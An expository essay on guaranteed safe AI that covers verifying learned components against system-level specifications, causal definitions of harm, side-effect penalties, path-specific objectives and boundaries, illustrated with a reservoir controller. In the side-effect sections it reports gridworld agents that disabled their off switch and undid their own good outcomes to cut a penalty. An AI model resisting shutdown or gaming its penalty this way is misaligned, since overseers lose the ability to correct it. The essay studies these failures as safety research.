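Some terms that defeat a definition turn out to be unnecessary. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, take the example of a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. A formal specification would have to state which arrays of pixels show a person, in any posture, clothing and light. They suggest that engineers needn't write it. They should specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example

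□ (moving → distance to the nearest object ≥ d)

This formula is about positions, and none of its terms refer to a component that learns. Similarly, in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the system to be verified can be the whole car, with the neural network as one component.

The change reduces the grounding problem but doesn't remove it. The car now has to find the distance to the nearest object, which instruments can measure, instead of deciding whether the object is a person. Seshia and colleagues note that the formula also determines a set of sensors the car must have to check its own compliance. The drawback is that a car that keeps its distance from every object will also brake for a plastic bag.

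The proof still has to allow for mistakes by the learned component. In the world model, the objects have true positions, the cameras and the network produce a report of those positions, and the car acts on the report. So the engineers need to know how wrong the report can be before the car breaks the rule. Rueß and Burton propose working backwards from the set of safe states to compute the controller's *weakest precondition*, the largest set of situations from which its response keeps the system safe. That set becomes the requirement on the perception component.

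The reservoir gives a simple case. Suppose water spills over the dam and into the town when storage exceeds 60 million cubic metres. At most 6 million can flow in on any day, and fully open gates release 8 million. The controller opens the gates fully whenever a neural network, which estimates storage from satellite images, reports 50 million or more. On days when the gates open, storage falls by at least 2 million. On other days the report is below 50 million, and storage might rise by 6 million. If the network never understates storage by more than 4 million, the true figure that morning is below 54 million, and by the next morning it is still below 60 million. The requirement on the network is therefore

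reported storage ≥ true storage − 4 million

The requirement doesn't need a definition of what a full reservoir looks like from space. It allows overstated storage because, although that wastes water, it doesn't break this particular rule.

That line has to include the true storage. Rueß and Burton's formula requires only that the report fall in the set the controller can handle, so a network that always reported a half-empty reservoir would satisfy the formula's literal wording.

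With their method, engineers can also tell when changing one part means they must recheck another. If they lower the opening point to 48 million, the controller can tolerate an error of 6 million, so the old evidence about the network still suffices. If they raise it to 52 million, the tolerance shrinks to 2 million and they have to verify the network again. Rueß and Burton print the condition for a harmless update the other way round, apparently by mistake. They describe these as initial ideas that still need testing on demanding real systems.

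The calculation also assumes that inflow stays within 6 million cubic metres a day. Seshia and colleagues recommend that designers identify such assumptions explicitly and choose ones the system can monitor while it runs. If inflow passes 5 million and is still rising, the operators know that the guarantee is about to lapse. When nobody can derive a component's exact requirement, Seshia and colleagues suggest inferring a "likely specification" from its observed behaviour. This specification is good enough for testing the component, because the proof of safety depends on the property of the whole system.

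### Whether open-ended harms can be formalised at all

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that the harms people fear most from advanced AI don't correspond to quantities like distances and water levels. For misinformation and dangerous DNA, for example, both the predicate and the world model are missing. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone depends on who repeats it and where, and a genuine photograph can mislead under the wrong caption, so it isn't clear which parts of the world, or whose minds, a model would have to include. Whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends on what it does inside a human body, and no simulation of a body comes close to the necessary detail.

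Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this about chatbots. They consider a weaker rule, that the system must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and note that verifying it would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model. Several of their example specifications are still English sentences. One requires a household robot to navigate around people while ensuring that no harm comes to them, which assumes a definition of harm.

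Defenders have several answers, which don't all address the same objection. Martinez Suñe, replying to a critic who took advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero, points out that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm. That is correct, and the town's limit is an example. But a limit on the chance of misinformation still needs a definition of misinformation.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and possibly more. For example, a model may include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, and a proof can rely on that limit without the exact temperature. The reservoir's inflow limit works in the same way. The method suits quantities with natural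 limits, but nobody can state such a limit for a reader's response to a persuasive message. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model in which people might do anything after reading anything would be sound, but no message would be safe under it, so only a chatbot that never answers would meet the specification.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, would check a property that is easier to formalise. In a comment on the same essay he proposes a *gatekeeper*, a simple trusted program between a powerful AI system and a machine that can act on the world. For a DNA synthesiser, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would refuse everything else. Whether a sequence is on the list is easy to formalise and check. The board still has to judge which sequences are safe, without a formula,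 and a laboratory with a harmless new sequence has to wait for approval. Omohundro says he and his co-author on an earlier paper never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. Yet the paper he wrote with Dalrymple and colleagues proposes an AI system able to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set bound. The critics' objection defeats the proposal for that system, but not the proposal for a gatekeeper that checks a list.

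In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification but that many papers claim too much for it. He attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and was offered co-authorship. Commenting on Ammann's essay, he complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general to argue that it is necessary. He also says that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee. That criticism is mistaken, because operators monitor the assumptions behind the guarantee, such as the inflow limit.

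The complaint about feasibility and necessity is harder to answer. The defenders' best examples are systems that affect the world through a narrow channel, such as a gate setting, an order for DNA or a login request. A program can check what passes through these channels against a predicate that people can write down. A chatbot also has a single channel, its text, but the harm comes from what readers do with it, and nobody has found a property of the text that would rule out misinformation the way keeping a minimum distance rules out collisions.

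## Defining harm with causal models

Some specifications use the word "harm", such as a requirement that a household robot move around people without harming them. A verifier can check such a specification only if someone has defined harm. The definition has to do more than list bad states, because a person can be badly off without anyone having harmed them. For example, if a storm would have flooded a farmer's field whatever the reservoir controller did, the controller did not harm the farmer. A definition of harm therefore needs a definition of causation, which computer scientists have mostly taken from causal models.

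### Causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* describes a situation with variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that fixes its value. In this model of one day at one farm below the dam, only the rain R comes from outside:

G = full if R is heavy, otherwise half

W = 70 if R is heavy and G is full; 30 if R is heavy and G is half; 0 if R is light

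u = 1 − W/100

G is the gate opening, W is the depth of water on the field in centimetres, and u is the farmer's *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well things turn out for him. In heavy rain the controller opens the gate fully, the water is 70 centimetres deep and the farmer's utility is 0.3.

To find out what a half-open gate would have done, the modeller makes an *intervention*. She replaces the equation for G with the fixed value "half", keeps the heavy rain, and recalculates the rest. W becomes 30 and u becomes 0.7. Records of days with a half-open gate would give the wrong answer, because the controller opens the gate halfway only in light rain, when the field stays dry anyway.

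### An avoidable fall below a default

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues adopt a simplified form of the definition that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). It adds a *default utility* to the causal model, meaning the utility that is normal or expected in the circumstances. An event harms a person if

1. the utility of the actual outcome is below the default, and
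2. an alternative event would have caused an outcome with a higher utility.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also measure how much harm there was:

harm = max(0, min(default, alternative) − actual)

If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest figure counts. For the farmer, the actual utility is 0.3 and the alternative utility is 0.7.

| Default utility | Is 0.3 below the default? | Would halfway have been better? | Harm |
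|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | yes | yes | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | no | yes | none |

The facts are the same in every row. A default of 0.8 might suit a field that rarely floods, and 0.25 might suit one that its owner bought cheaply because the town had set it aside as a flood plain.

The second condition covers cases where nobody could have helped the person more. If a disease can only be cured temporarily, even a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of good health. The surgeon has still done no harm, because no alternative would have done better.

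Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as a strength. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by euthanasia can trace their disagreement to different defaults. That helps in analysing a dispute after the event, but in a specification somebody has to choose the default before verification starts. A developer who sets it low enough can prove that almost anything is harmless, so the town council would need to approve the default as carefully as it approves the permitted risk.

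### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the account most common among philosophers, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a *default action* instead of a default utility:

harm of an action = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the action taken)

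The expectation is over the possible outcomes of the default action, given everything that did happen. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The farmer's harm is 0.4 if the default is to open the gate halfway, but 0 if the default is an old operating rule of opening it fully in heavy rain.

Their main example concerns a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under either treatment 80 per cent of patients survive. With "no treatment" as the default action, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically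 prefer treatment 1.

An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to share that preference. Richens and colleagues proved that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between that action and the default. An extra unit of harm therefore lowers the agent's expected utility by as much as an extra unit of benefit raises it.

"Counterfactual Harm" defines an action as *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. It proves that, for nearly any utility function that depends on outcomes, the environment can change so that maximising expected utility permits a strictly harmful action. A second theorem extends this to every objective that scores only actions and outcomes, including rewards learned from human feedback. Retraining the agent after the change does not help, because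 the fault is in the objective.

The first theorem is weaker than it sounds. No action can have higher expected utility than one that maximises it, so the theorem concerns ties like the one between the two treatments. A rule that breaks ties in favour of less harm would be enough to avoid the problem. The second theorem is more worrying, because pursuing an objective other than the person's own utility can both lower that utility and increase harm. In an example from Richens and colleagues, an agent avoids variable results as a form of caution. If untreated patients' results start to vary a great deal and treated patients' results vary less, the agent chooses a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than the best one.

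Their remedy is to maximise expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. They proved that, for any λ above zero, this objective never permits a strictly harmful action in any environment. However, calculating the harm requires a causal model that is still correct after the environment has changed.

They tested the remedy on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a published model that predicts how much each daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Near the most effective dose, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could avoid 90 per cent of the expected harm and lose only 2 per cent of the effect. "Harm" here means that the patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without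 the drug, so the figures leave out side effects. The figures also depend on the model's estimate of how the same patient would have done without the drug, which no trial can observe.

### Damage that would have happened anyway

Suppose the controller opens the gate at noon and floods the field. This lowers the reservoir and saves an old embankment, which would otherwise have burst at three o'clock and flooded the field to the same depth. Because the field would have flooded either way, the simple test in the appendix of Dalrymple and colleagues implies that opening the gate did the farmer no harm. That seems wrong, since the water in his field came through the gate.

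The full definition of Beckers and colleagues deals with this. When they consider what would have happened without an event, they may hold other variables at their actual values. The embankment did not burst, so they can hold it intact. With the gate shut, the field then stays dry, so opening the gate caused the flood and harmed the farmer. Their own example is Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him.

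If the burst embankment would also have swept away the farmhouse, opening the gate still harms the farmer on this definition, but does not *strictly* harm him, because he would have ended up worse off if the gate had stayed closed. Whether an action strictly harms someone depends on which alternatives the model contains. In another of their examples, a driverless car swerves into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. The swerve injures the passenger, Bob, but the collision would have injured him more severely. If the only options are to swerve or to do nothing, the car has harmed Bob but not strictly harmed him. Bob insists that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If the model includes a third option, "alert Bob", and assumes he is right, the car has strictly harmed him.

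Richens and colleagues instead count only the gate's direct effect on the field and leave out its effect through the embankment. But they don't think one should always do this, and they compare two stories to show why. In one, a thief takes a dollar from Bob, which stops a more skilled thief from taking two. In the other, Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two stories have the same causal model, but people tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm, one that counts every effect and one that counts only direct effects, and that the person asking must say which they mean.

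Beckers and colleagues object that the method of Richens and colleagues lets a modeller tailor the verdict by choosing which effects to count. Richens and colleagues reply that holding variables fixed, as Beckers and colleagues do, finds harm where there was none. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy marksman would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first marksman did not fire, the soldier would have lived had the officer attempted the rescue. By the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the officer has therefore harmed him, and even strictly harmed him. The officer could not have saved the soldier, so this objection seems strong to me.

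Neither account handles cases with two sufficient causes well. Suppose a second dam on another tributary has its own controller, both controllers open their gates, and either release alone would have ruined the farmer's crop. If either gate had stayed shut, the other release would still have ruined it. Holding variables fixed at their actual values doesn't change this, because both gates were in fact open. Neither controller on its own therefore counts as having harmed the farmer. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the two releases together harmed him, and each is only part of the cause. If the council requires each controller separately to do no harm, both can pass while the farmer loses his crop every year, so the requirement has to cover the two controllers jointly.

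### Failing to help

Suppose the controller could send spare water to a second farmer, which would raise her utility from 0.5 to 0.6, but doesn't. Both accounts use a default to decide whether this harms her, because simply comparing the outcome with what could have happened would count every failure to do a favour as harm. If she has no right to the water, her default utility is 0.5 and withholding it does no harm. If she has a contract for it, her default utility is 0.6 and the harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues would express the same difference by making "deliver the water" the default action only when there is a contract.

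Choosing a default action is difficult. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action matches the default, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural default here is no treatment, which correctly counts the prescription as harmful. But Beckers and colleagues point out that, under this default, a hospital that treated nobody would cause no harm.

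The same flaw would be dangerous in a specification for the reservoir. If the default action is to leave the gates alone, a controller that keeps them shut while water pours over the dam does no harm by definition, and a verifier could prove it. A default utility avoids this, because flooded homes are below any reasonable default and opening the gates earlier would have kept them dry. But if everyone's default is "dry" and a storm is so large that every gate setting floods somebody, each setting harms the people it floods whom another setting would have spared. No policy then satisfies "never harm anyone", so this specification also needs a numerical limit.

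### Adding up harm over chances and people

The simplest way to handle uncertainty is to multiply the harm in each possible case by its probability and add the results. Minimising this expected harm can lead to a different choice from maximising expected utility. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on a medicine that keeps her stable, with utility 0.5, or have an operation that either cures her or kills her. If the operation kills one patient in ten, it has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.5. If her default is full health, their formula gives the medicine an expected harm of 0.45 and the operation 0.05, so the operation is also better on that measure. (Their own figures for this case skip part of the formula but give the same ranking.) If she has lived with the medicine for years and her default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm, and a doctor who minimises expected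 harm leaves her on it.

Harms to different people can be combined by adding them, but this assumes that a harm of 0.1 to one person equals a harm of 0.1 to another, which people may reject. A sum of harms can differ from a sum of utilities in a way that protects individuals. In an old puzzle, a hospital could save five dying patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. Adding up utilities favours killing him. Beckers and colleagues take everyone's present state of health as the default and conclude that killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

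That conclusion requires a particular reading of "present state of health". The five patients will die without the organs. If the default for each is their health today, with a utility of perhaps 0.3, then letting them die leaves each 0.3 below the default, when killing Billy would have saved them. The five harms add up to 1.5, against 1 for Billy. The argument for killing him fails only if the patients' default already includes dying of their illness. The default therefore has to include the moral judgement that the patients have no claim on Billy's organs.

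Beckers and colleagues also suggest a more direct form of protection. The modeller lists in advance the groups that should not bear a disproportionate share of the harm, and a group may be a single person. If the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average for everybody by more than a margin β, the total goes up by a penalty α. Suppose that opening the gate fully harms only our farmer, by 0.4 with a default of 0.8. Opening it halfway leaves a hundred cellars slightly damp, a harm of 0.01 each. Without the penalty, the totals are 0.4 and 1.0, so the gate opens fully and the farmer's field floods. If the farmer is a listed group, with β at 0.3 and α at 1, the penalty raises the total for full opening to 1.4, so the gate opens halfway. The result depends on α, β and the list of groups, and Beckers and colleagues don't say how to choose them.

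Small risks to many people raise a different problem. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that most people consider one premature death worse than five million moderate headaches, the headaches worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people, and those risks worse than the one death, so the ranking is circular. Beckers and colleagues reply that people are thinking of two different risks. Norcross compares the headaches with the danger of driving out to buy medicine, which people treat as zero, and the single death with the danger of a poisonous gas, which they exaggerate. If the probabilities are adjusted to match, the ranking is no longer circular.

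They apply the same probability weighting to driverless cars. In their example, a trip at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves it. A slower trip lowers the passenger's utility by 0.1, and death lowers it by a million. Expected harm per trip is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the slower car is less harmful. Most people still want the faster one. If they round the chance of a crash down to zero, as they seem to, the harm at the speed limit becomes zero and the faster car is less harmful.

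This would be a poor basis for a safety specification, even if it describes how people feel. In a region with ten million such trips a day, the higher speed would kill about five more people daily, yet the weighted total harm would be zero. Exaggerating a risk can do just as much harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths rose significantly. Beckers and colleagues accept that a policymaker has to weigh how people judge risks against how they should judge them.

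### What remains disputed

The two groups disagree even about the treatments in the first example. Beckers and colleagues count all 20 per cent of patients whom treatment 2 kills as harmed, because the treatment killed them, even if the disease would have done so later. They also compare each treatment with every available option. Of the 20 per cent who die after treatment 1, four in five would have survived with treatment 2, so by this definition treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of all patients.

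| | Share harmed by treatment 1 | Share harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 per cent |
| Beckers and colleagues | 16 per cent | 20 per cent |

Treatment 1 ranks higher under both definitions. But if a regulator allowed a treatment to harm at most 12 per cent of patients, both treatments would pass under one definition and fail under the other.

A trial also cannot show which figures are right. It measures how many patients die with a treatment and how many die without it, but not what would have happened to the same patient both ways. With either treatment, 20 per cent of patients die, compared with 50 per cent of untreated patients. From these rates alone, the share of patients who would die if treated but recover if untreated could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, so the claim that treatment 1 is harmless depends on knowing how it works. For the reservoir,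 a model can provide the missing comparison by rerunning the same storm, but only if it is right about floods that never happened.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give this as one reason to abandon such comparisons. Their other reason is a hypothetical example with three ways to manage latent tuberculosis and six possible outcomes, ranked from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6).

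| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | one-sixth die (1); five-sixths still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | half develop extensive drug resistance (2); half recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | five-sixths develop resistance to weak antibiotics (3); one-sixth recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms will end up prescribing weak antibiotics. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would have been better off with no treatment.

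Sawant and Stensrud propose calling a treatment harmful only if its average utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. Trials can measure average utility, and comparing averages can't produce a circular ranking. But this definition loses the distinction that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture, because it rates the two treatments with equal survival rates as equal. It also shifts the dispute to which utilities to use. Sawant and Stensrud give two utility scales that put the six outcomes in the same order but produce opposite rankings of the three treatments.

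The circle arises because the doctor counts people without regard to how much each gains or loses, and changes the baseline at every step. Richens and colleagues measure the size of the harm against one fixed default action, so each treatment gets a single score and no circle can form. The same problem can still arise with software updates. If the town compares each new version of the controller only with the previous one, and approves it whenever more residents gain than lose, a series of approved updates can leave most residents worse off than at the start.

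Computation is another obstacle. Beckers and colleagues proved that deciding whether an event caused harm is NP-hard in general, so the time required probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect practical models to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues doubt that, and note that the method cannot handle the continuous range of doses in their drug model. For a reservoir controller that chooses among ten gate settings each day, there are 10³⁶⁵ possible sequences of settings in a year to compare with the one it chose.

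Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition "just a starting point" and say that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly". The reservoir's designers could make it manageable by allowing only one alternative, the old operating rule, and assuming by default that every home stays dry. The definition then reduces to the simple counterfactual requirement that no home floods if it would have stayed dry under the old rule. It would no longer count a flood as harm if the old rule would also have caused it, even if a better controller could have prevented it.

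## Narrower properties used in place of harm

The reservoir's designers can sometimes avoid defining harm by finding a simpler property that rules it out. Suppose the river overflows in the town only when it carries more than 10 million cubic metres in a day, and the streams that join it below the dam add at most 4 million. Two rules are then enough to keep homes dry:

□ (daily release ≤ 6 million)

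□ (storage ≤ 60 million)

The limit on releases keeps the river within its banks, and the limit on storage keeps water from going over the dam. Neither limit is defined in terms of people, homes or defaults. A controller can obey both limits, because at most 6 million flows in on any day.

Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions "conservative", meaning that they are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so they also rule out some harmless actions. On a dry day, when the streams carry 1 million, the gates could safely release 8 million, but the limit is 6 million. If engineers want to empty a full reservoir at that inflow to repair the dam, the limit makes the job take twelve days instead of nine.

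A condition can stand in for harm only if someone shows that, in the world model, meeting it keeps people safe. Researchers have proposed several candidates for AI systems in general. Some are not enough to keep people safe, and others are so strict that a system obeying them could do little.

### Limits on side effects

Designers can't list every kind of damage in advance, so one approach is to limit how much a system changes the world at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split any such limit into two choices. The *baseline* is the state used for comparison, and the *deviation measure* d says how far the actual state is from it. At each step the agent receives

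r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state that its action led to, s′ is the baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A verifier could use the same measure in a fixed limit, such as □ (d ≤ 0.1). Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty because a fixed limit makes no exceptions. A ban on irreversible changes would also ban omelettes, however much people wanted one, since nobody can unbreak an egg.

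The choice of baseline can reverse how an action is judged. Suppose a reservoir is nearly full, a storm is due tonight, and the designers measure change by counting the homes whose condition, dry or flooded, differs from the baseline. The storm will flood 40 homes if the gates stay shut and none if the controller opens them now.

| Action | Homes flooded | Change from the starting state | Change from inaction |
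|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gates shut | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Open the gates now | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If the limit is ten homes, a designer who compares outcomes with the starting state forbids leaving the gates shut, while one who compares them with inaction forbids opening the gates.

Using the starting state as the baseline gives the sensible answer here, but it also gives the agent a reason to prevent every change, including changes it did not cause. A controller limited in this way would hold back the spring flood that a wetland needs. Krakovna and colleagues showed the fault in a *gridworld*, a simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to another square. With the starting state as the baseline, agents learned to take the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it.

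Using inaction as the baseline causes a different problem, called *offsetting*. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise destroy it. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, it counts as a deviation from the baseline as long as it stays intact. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a controller that had saved the 40 homes could lower its penalty by flooding them after the storm.

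The remedy is the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once, when it makes a change, and gains nothing by reversing the change later. Some effects take time to appear, so the method also simulates what would follow each option if the agent then did nothing further. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses this baseline. The baseline does not settle the storm case, because opening the gates still differs from doing nothing by 40 dry homes. Krakovna and colleagues point out a related weakness. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in a car that would have been wrecked anyway.

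### Which changes count

For the deviation measure, Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from state s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can be sure of eventually reaching x and 0 if it can't reach x. Suppose a toy river has ten states, and the agent could still reach all ten after doing nothing. An action that puts two of them permanently out of reach has a deviation of 0.2, and one that puts six out of reach has a deviation of 0.6. An older measure depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, so it would give both actions the maximum of 1. Under that measure, an agent that has broken one vase would get no further penalty for breaking more.

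Relative reachability counts only the loss of reachable states, so it gives opening the gates in the storm a smaller penalty. Opening them makes few or no states unreachable, because a dry town could still flood in a later storm, whereas nobody can undo the flooding once it has happened.

*Attainable utility preservation* counts something broader than reachable states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

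penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and R is the reward for the real task. For example, a controller might have two extra goals, a full reservoir and wet meadows. If it does nothing, it could earn 8 on the first and 2 on the second. If it drains the reservoir, it could earn 2 and 4. The changes of 6 and 2 add up to a penalty of 8, which is 0.8 after division by 10. With the default λ of 0.67, draining is worthwhile only if it earns at least 0.54 more on the real task than doing nothing.

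The extra goals needn't resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to avoid side effects in their gridworlds. They explain that a drastic action, such as breaking expensive equipment, changes the prospects of many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have written down. But the agent was too cautious to finish its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the target square ended the episode, which reduced the value of every extra goal to zero and left a net reward of 1 − λ.

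The penalty applies to gains as well as losses so that the agent has no reason to resist being turned off. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to achieve its goals, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalise this. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalised for every change did not.

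Even the two-sided penalty failed when an action's effects took time to appear. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent has two steps to disable the switch before shutdown. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, and each future step counts for 0.996 of the one before. For that goal, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The version of the agent that learned without a model of its world disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several further steps of inaction, which restores the larger penalty but requires a good model.

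These experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and used worlds of a few dozen squares. Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trying eight values in each world and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted. Designers who already had such a measure would have little need for the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact calculation, which compares every pair of states, is impractical beyond gridworlds.

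Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation to language models. It substantially reduced ethical violations in text games while preserving the score, and on a modified set of coding tasks it let weaker models restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned one. They list three defects of attainable utility preservation itself: it requires knowing the best achievable result for every extra goal, it has no principled way to choose λ, and it guarantees nothing about how often the agent does damage. For agents built on language models, researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating a system rather than when training it, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

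*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that such penalties protect the agent's own options rather than other people's. If a release ruins a farmer's well that the controller could never have used, the loss may barely change the penalty. A small change in the agent's prospects is therefore not sufficient for safety unless the designers also show that people's prospects change with the agent's.

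### No incentive to influence

Another approach is to look at what the system gains by making a change, without limiting the change's size. Suppose the town rewards the controller for meeting farmers' demand for water. The controller could earn a high reward by letting the fields dry out until the farmers give up their thirstiest crops, making demand easy to meet. The designers are sure the controller shouldn't choose the farmers' crops, even though they don't know which crops the farmers should grow.

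Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part of the world *delicate*: it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They use a *causal influence diagram*, a chart of which variables affect which, with the agent's actions and rewards marked. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it could change its expected reward by setting that variable separately from everything else. Everitt and colleagues proved a simple test in 2021. A diagram allows such an incentive over X exactly when arrows lead from the action to X and on to the reward:

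action → X → reward

For the controller, the path runs from gates to crops to score. Water affects crops, so the designers can't remove the arrow from gates to crops. They can exclude its effect from the calculation by scoring each gate setting using the crops the farmers would have grown under some default policy, such as the old operating rule. Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective*.

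Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates every action as though the person were still on the path, so the short path appears worthless and it takes the long one. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short path, which was now clear. On a score that deducted 11 for barging, the ordinary agent got −1, the path-specific agent got 1, and the path-specific agent with random actions got 0.9.

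The result was less clear-cut in a simulated news recommender, where the delicate variable was users' tastes. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and an ordinary recommender gradually made their tastes more predictable. The path-specific objective slowed this change with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations changed users' tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do damage. They add that earlier proposals assume this without stating it, including a 2020 requirement by Armstrong and colleagues that an agent's actions must not influence how it learns its reward function. One example can show that something is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability. The farmers' crops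 probably aren't stable, because a controller with no incentive to influence what the farmers grow could still drain the fields for some other reason and kill the crops. The objective is also hard to estimate. Experiments generally can't reveal effects along a single path more than one step ahead, so the designers have to compute them in a simulation.

So Dalrymple and colleagues claim too much when they list "no incentive" among the sufficient conditions. Their example is also much stricter, since it requires an AI system to have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. That may suit a program that only answers questions, but a reservoir controller needs an incentive to influence the river.

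### Boundaries between agents

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in a series of essays in 2022, suggested starting from the boundaries that living things and institutions already have, such as skin, a garden fence or a computer firewall. Each separates an inside from an outside and lets some things through. One way to put respect for a boundary in mathematics is

I(inside tomorrow; outside today | inside today, boundary today) = 0

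The symbol I denotes *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another once you know the variables after the bar. It is zero here if the outside affects the inside only through the boundary. For a house, the boundary might be the doors, windows and taps. If the river seeps up through the foundations, knowing the state of the river helps predict the state of the cellar tomorrow, even if you already know the state of the boundary, so the value is above zero.

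A measure that counts only what bypasses a boundary's openings stays at zero when a flood pours in through the front door, because the water enters the same way a visitor would. A usable specification therefore also has to state who controls each opening and what they have agreed to let in. Dalrymple has suggested respect for boundaries as a core for safety specifications because it may exclude the worst outcomes without a full account of what people value. However, this rule can block protective action when boundaries conflict. If no water may cross a farm's boundary without the owner's consent, one farmer can veto a release of floodwater that would save the town.

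### Accepting shutdown

The reservoir's operators will want a button that turns the controller off. The obvious formula is

□ (pressed → ◇≤1 off)

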